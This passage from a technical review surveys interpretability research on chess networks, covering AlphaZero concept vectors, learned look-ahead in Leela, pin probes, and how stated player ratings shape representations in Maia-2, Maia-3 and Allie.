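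Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors. For each vector, they collected example positions and tested whether another AI agent improved faster at such positions after training on them. Examples chosen with a random vector wouldn't help the agent. They also kept only vectors containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. To choose which layers to search, they counted the dimensions spanned by the activations for 17,184 positions from each source. AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions in the last layer before the output heads and in the policy layer, but fewer in the raw input.

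In the final test, four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the new concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. In one example, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board.

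After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose its moves more often. The study only compared four players' choices before and after, so they may simply have become used to this kind of puzzle. More importantly for linear directions, both the grandmasters and the AI agent learned from positions, not from the vector. Their improvement suggests that the vector selects positions with something useful in common, but doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the vector to choose moves.

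The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes a test closer to that question. The test amplifies concept vectors inside AlphaZero, the same general kind of intervention as Karvonen's steering.

### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Some of its newer networks are transformers that treat each square as a token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether one of these networks works out future moves before it chooses the current one. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network has 15 layers and 768 numbers per square. Jenner and colleagues report that it reaches a Lichess rating of over 2600 without search.

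The researchers used puzzles that were hard but solvable for the network, each with a single best line at least three moves long. They changed each puzzle slightly, ran the network on the changed version and copied a small part of its activations into a run on the original. Copying the activations of a single square changed the output a lot when that square was involved in future best moves, which shows that those activations matter.

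Jenner and colleagues also identified one attention head that carries information from the destination square of a future move back to that of the current move. Disabling such heads in a targeted way had unusually large effects. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The move two turns ahead is a good test case for directions that represent something absent from the output, because Leela's policy output covers only the current move. The later move affects that output indirectly, by changing which move is best now. McGrath and colleagues similarly point out that AlphaZero's loss rewards the network for anticipating a move's consequences, because the training targets come from a search that has already explored them.

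The 92% applies to puzzles with a single clear solution that the network can find. In quieter positions there may be no definite future move to represent. The post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* also questions whether the causal evidence shows an algorithm at work. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies the original Leela network, which receives the previous seven positions, instead of the version Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned. It argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead. If so, the network may represent a good continuation and still choose a different move.

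A more recent Leela network departs even further from the log-odds argument. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes its policy head, which multiplies a vector for the starting square by a vector for the destination. Leaving out constants, the logit for a move from square $i$ to square $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j ,$$

where the network computes both $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the position. The log-odds of two destinations for the same piece are $q_i\cdot(k_j - k_{j'})$. In a language model, the vectors for the output options are fixed weights. Here both factors change with the position, so the log-odds aren't a linear function of the activations even in the output head. Fitting McGrath and colleagues' probes to this network and to one with a linear output head would show whether that makes concepts harder to read.

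### Pins and the placebo direction

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests for absolute pins, another concept that has no label in the model's output. The study's chess transformer predicts which value bucket each possible move falls into and chooses a move without search. Pins affect these values, but no bucket stands for a pin. The pin probe beat all its baselines.

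The pin direction, a contrastive vector, changed the predicted values less than the placebo direction, which represents a king lined up with a long-range piece. Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, but most of these alignments aren't pins.

This means that a large change in the output isn't enough to identify pins as the cause. The network may still use pins, because alignments also matter for other reasons, including checks and discovered attacks, so the placebo was bound to have some effect.

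The study repeated the tests on a version with 9 million parameters instead of 270 million. In both networks, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where the intervention had the greatest effect, as with Chess-GPT's board representation.

### Comparing Chess-GPT and AlphaZero

| | Chess-GPT | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Moves as text, one character at a time | Planes showing the current position and the seven before it |
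| Training games | 16 million human games | Games against itself |
| Training target | The next character | The search's move probabilities and the game's result |
| Output | Softmax over 32 characters | Softmax over 4,672 moves, and a value |
| Concepts probed | The piece on each square, White's skill | 93 Stockfish terms and 116 custom concepts |
| Type of probe | Ordinary linear probes | Sparse linear probes |
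| Causal tests | Deleting pieces, steering skill | None by McGrath and colleagues, amplifying concept vectors by Schut and colleagues |

Every row differs, so we can't identify from the comparison which factor makes Chess-GPT's directions linear. But one example is enough to show that a factor isn't necessary for linear chess concepts in general. Stockfish's total score is largely linear in AlphaZero's activations, so a network doesn't need text, human games or a next-token target to develop such a direction.

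The same reasoning doesn't rule out the softmax, because both networks have one. AlphaZero also has a value output, so its training directly favors representing much of what Stockfish's score measures. Training one version of AlphaZero only to predict moves and another only to predict values would show how much of the linear structure depends on each output.

The concepts probed also barely overlap. McGrath and colleagues didn't probe for skill, and finding the pieces in AlphaZero would be trivial because the board is its input. The closest match is HaileyStormC's Mamba model, which was trained on game records and linearly probed for an engine's evaluation and material balance. Fitting McGrath and colleagues' probes to Chess-GPT would allow a direct comparison on the same concepts. But inferring who is playing would help AlphaZero so little in training that comparing skill directions requires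 a different network that takes the board as input and is trained on the moves of players of known strength.

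## Chess networks that are told the player's rating

The nine original Maia networks each learned to predict human moves from games in a single rating band, so any difference between a weak Maia and a strong one could come from their separate training. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine with one network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Researchers can now keep the position and the weights fixed, change only a player's rating, and see what changes inside the network.

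Sharing one set of weights also makes the predictions more consistent. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rises steadily with the rating in about 27% of positions with Maia-2, compared with 1% across the original networks. Sharing isn't necessary for accuracy, though. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) trains a separate network for each 100-point band and reports more accurate predictions than Maia-2's in every band.

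### How the rating enters the network

Maia-2 first uses convolutions to turn the current board into eight feature maps. Two transformer blocks then combine these maps, and only these blocks use the ratings. Tang and colleagues grouped ratings into bands, each with its own learned vector, instead of using a plain number because they didn't expect play to change in proportion to the rating. The notation in the original paper implies 12 bands, but later work on Maia-2 gives 11, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

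In an attention layer, the product of a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ determines how much feature map $i$ takes from feature map $j$. Maia-2 turns the two players' vectors into one vector $s$ and adds it to every query. Leaving out a constant scale, the attention score becomes

$$(q_i + s)\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot k_j + s\cdot k_j .$$

The last term depends on both the ratings and the position, so a rating raises or lowers attention to particular features of the board. Skill can therefore have opposite effects in different positions.

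Maia-3, the model that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained to predict human moves, is a transformer with one token per square. It receives the ratings at the input, attached to all 64 squares. The vector for a rating $k$ is

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

Training sets the two end points, which correspond to ratings of 0 and 5000. The same formula can be written as

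$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}}),$$

so every extra 100 points moves the vector one fiftieth of the way along the same straight line.

Maia-3 is designed to place ratings on a line between two end points, so a linear probe could read the rating perfectly from the input of an untrained model, as long as the two random end points differed. Monroe and colleagues note that a plain number would work just as well. Maia-3 therefore provides no evidence that training produces linear skill directions.

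The band vectors in Maia-2 would be more informative because the design does not force them onto a line. Players in neighbouring bands choose similar moves, so some ordering would be unsurprising, but the vectors could follow a curve.

### Chess concepts at different ratings

A network that plays badly at a low stated rating may have lost information about the position, or it may still have it and use it differently. *Playing Dumb*, by Jiao and colleagues, tested this by fitting linear probes to Maia-2 for 172 chess concepts. Each concept is a yes-or-no fact about the current board, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king or whether the player to move can capture the queen. They balanced the data so that guessing is right half the time, and used the same positions at all 11 ratings.

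The probes were 96.0% accurate on average after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy barely changed with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 ratings was 0.57 percentage points.

Probes fitted at one rating also worked at the others, with an average accuracy of about 95.5%. Probes fitted at the highest rating had an error rate of about 7% at the lowest, compared with the usual 4%. The rating therefore does change how the network represents these concepts, but not by much. Jiao and colleagues conclude that weaker play doesn't come from losing the concepts.

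Maia-2's design makes part of this result unsurprising. The convolutions process the position before the rating has any effect, and the residual stream carries their output past both transformer blocks. A concept that is already linearly readable in that output would stay readable at every rating unless the blocks removed it. Probes fitted just before the first block would show how many of the 172 concepts fall into this group. Most of the concepts are also quite basic, as 128 of them are about whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders.

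Tang and colleagues had already found that broader judgements vary more with rating. Their probes could read two simple facts, having both bishops and being able to capture the queen, equally well at all ratings. The probes were better at reading Stockfish's overall evaluation of middlegame positions, and its scoring of White's pieces, at higher ratings. A low rating may therefore make an overall assessment harder to read while facts about individual pieces stay readable. Jiao and colleagues limited their list to facts that a program can compute from the current board, and say that planning and long-term judgement still need testing.

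A Princeton senior thesis, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* (2026), reports that most concepts become easier to decode from Maia engines as the emulated skill rises. A paper with the same title reports this for many concepts. The results may conflict with those of Jiao and colleagues because of the choice of concepts or engine. If the comparison involved the original Maia networks, a network trained only on weaker players' moves may have learned less about some concepts. That wouldn't show what happens when one network receives a lower rating.

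### Retraining the output layer

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether Maia-2's activations at low ratings contain enough information to choose better moves. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, chooses the best move at some higher rating, and keeps choosing it at all ratings above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

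For each concept, they kept the positions where the best move deals with the concept and the blunder doesn't. If the concept is a threat to a piece, for example, a move can deal with it by moving or defending that piece. For each of the 71 concepts with enough positions, they retrained a separate copy of Maia-2's linear output layer to choose the best move at every rating, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The output layer contains 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters.

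They also tried steering the network without changing the output layer. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations in the second transformer block, then multiplied the features most closely associated with each concept by a factor of up to 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table gives the percentage of best moves on positions held out from training.

| Stated rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
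|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The unchanged network's accuracy rises steeply partly because of how the positions were selected. At the lowest rating, every prediction is wrong by definition. The 14.4% is the average accuracy at that rating and the next one, so if the two count equally, Maia-2 would be right about 29% of the time at the second. In ordinary positions, changing the rating would make much less difference.

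Jiao and colleagues tested in three ways whether the new output layers had learned the answers themselves. First, they used held-out positions, which rules out memorising individual positions. Second, they applied each layer to the other concepts. It did worse than the original layer in every band except the lowest, so retraining hadn't produced a better player in general. Third, they retrained the layers using only activations from the highest rating. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so most of the gain didn't depend on fitting the activations at low ratings.

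None of these tests removes the hint given by using a separate layer for each concept. Suppose the concept is that the opponent has a poorly defended piece on e5. In all the training and test positions for this concept, the best move deals with that piece, usually by capturing it. A layer that favoured moves to e5 would get many of these positions right and do badly on other concepts. It could learn this preference from high-rating activations alone. A weak human player would also find more captures if told which piece to look at.

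The activations at low ratings therefore contain enough information to find most of the best moves once something outside the network has identified the relevant concept. This does not show that the network could have found those moves unaided. Training one output layer on all 71 concepts would be a better test, because that layer would have to determine which concept matters in each position.

Steering also depends on someone choosing the concept, but it has the advantage of amplifying only features already active in the position, because multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero. Steering the concept features reached 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. It changed the accuracy of the original concept probes by only 0.86 points on average. These results suggest that the concept features influence the move too little at low ratings, at least in these positions.

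Jiao and colleagues point out that these experiments don't show that the rating normally has its effect at the output layer. The original output layer is the same for all ratings and never receives the rating, so the network can switch from a blunder to the best move only if the rating has already changed the final activation along the direction that separates the two moves. The transformer blocks must make that change, even if they leave most of the concept information in place.

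### Higher ratings use deeper layers

Maia-3 has more layers in which to look for such changes. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the version with 23 million parameters, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the sum of these changes for layer $\ell$, ignoring their signs, the average depth is

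$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

A rating that made every head's effect larger by the same factor would leave $D$ unchanged, because $D$ is a ratio.

Litman chose forks, moves in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once. Litman collected 500 for each of four kinds of piece and kept those that were Maia-3's first choice at all ratings from 700 to 2500. The average depth increased at every 100-point step for all four pieces. The table gives the total shift in layers for the forks and for two other moves in the same positions: the most likely move that isn't a fork, and the most likely move that leaves a piece to be captured for free.

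| Forking piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder | Share of the fork's shift between 700 and 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 47% |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 56% |

The last column shows that around half of the shift or more occurs in the first 400 of the 1,800 points. Maia-3's later computations are therefore not linear in the rating, even though each step moves the rating vector at its input by the same amount along a straight line.

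As a control for confidence, the computation of other moves also shifts deeper at higher ratings, even though those moves become less likely. This suggests that the shift doesn't just reflect the network's growing preference for forks. The probability of the best other move falls from 13–15% to 6–9%, and the probability of blunders falls by a third in the bishop positions and by more than half in the rest.

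Confidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it, since forks shift two to three times as far as moves that become less likely. Litman's tests on chess puzzles provide some evidence against confidence playing even a part. The winning move in sacrifice puzzles shifted no further than the best other move in the same position, even though stronger players presumably find such sacrifices more often.

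Litman checked the result without removing anything, by applying the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see how soon a move's logit builds up. At higher ratings, the fork's logit reached 75% of its final value later in the network.

The average moves deeper because later heads add to what an earlier head does, and the early layers still seem to take part in the computation. One head in the third layer contributes about the same amount at all ratings. For knight forks, two heads in the sixth and eighth layers become four to eight times as important as the rating rises, and account for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2500.

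It is less certain what those heads compute, because removing a head can show that a move depends on it without showing what the head does. Litman had previously called a head in the smallest Maia-3 a fork detector because removing it greatly reduced the logits of knight forks. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) reports further tests, which showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

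Litman compares the shift with research showing that expert players plan further ahead. But a layer doesn't correspond to a move of look-ahead, and in puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves, the shift didn't grow with the length of the solution. The main results come from one size of network, although Litman reports that early results in the other two sizes are similar.

Litman's result is compatible with the stable concepts in Maia-2, because later heads can use information differently without erasing it. Maia-3 would also allow a stricter test of that stability, because its rating is present from the start and can affect every part of the network that processes the position.

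### Allie, which reads the moves and the ratings

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* presents Allie, a model trained on 91 million Lichess games. Allie is closer to Chess-GPT because it has to work out the board from the moves. It places the stated ratings on a straight line between learned vectors for 500 and 3000, so its linear skill input is also built in. Maia-3 adopted this design.

Allie shows that stating a high rating doesn't guarantee strong play. Its developers had it play people on Lichess, setting its rating to match each opponent's. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500. When Allie could search through possible continuations, its performance against the strongest group rose to 2528. Without search, the network evidently couldn't find enough strong moves to play at its stated rating. This supports the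 same explanation for Chess-GPT's small gains from the normal starting position.

Past moves can still be useful when a model has the players' ratings. Maia-3 predicts human moves substantially better when it is given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues suggest that past play can reveal plans and weaknesses. The network may also detect when someone is playing above or below their rating, but plans alone could explain the improvement.

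Giving Allie false ratings would help distinguish between these explanations. For example, it could be given a rating of 2500 for both players in a game between beginners. If its predictions shifted towards beginners' moves as the game went on, that would suggest that it infers skill from the moves even when it is given a rating.

### A stated rating and an inferred one

The Maia results make it more plausible that Chess-GPT can produce both weak and strong moves with the same weights, and that a skill variable can change which move it chooses without removing basic information about the board. This fits Karvonen's finding that steering restores some of Chess-GPT's playing strength after random openings.

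Chess-GPT may not work the same way as Maia-2. Maia-2 processes the board before it uses the rating, while Chess-GPT has to infer both the board and the players' skill from the same text. Steering Chess-GPT towards weak play might therefore damage its internal representation of the board, which could explain part of the large drop in its win rate. Running the board probe while steering would test this. If the probe stayed as accurate, the weaker play would more likely come from how the network chooses moves.

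Results from networks that are given ratings also don't explain where Chess-GPT's linear skill direction comes from. The Maia networks and Allie receive skill as a vector, so if a probe recovers the rating from a later layer, the network may only have kept its input, as with piece positions in AlphaZero. These models are given an exact rating, while Chess-GPT has to average over possible skill levels. Averaging the predictions for a strong player and a weak one isn't the same as predicting the moves of a player of medium strength.

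Maia-2 could still help measure what Chess-GPT infers about a player's skill. A researcher could run Maia-2 on each position in a game, once per rating band with the opponent's rating held fixed, and record the probability it gives to the move the player chose. If each move depends only on the position and the ratings, combining these probabilities by Bayes' rule would estimate how likely each band is given the moves, which is what Chess-GPT should track. Comparing this estimate with Chess-GPT's activations could show whether its skill direction follows the probability that a player is strong or the log-odds.
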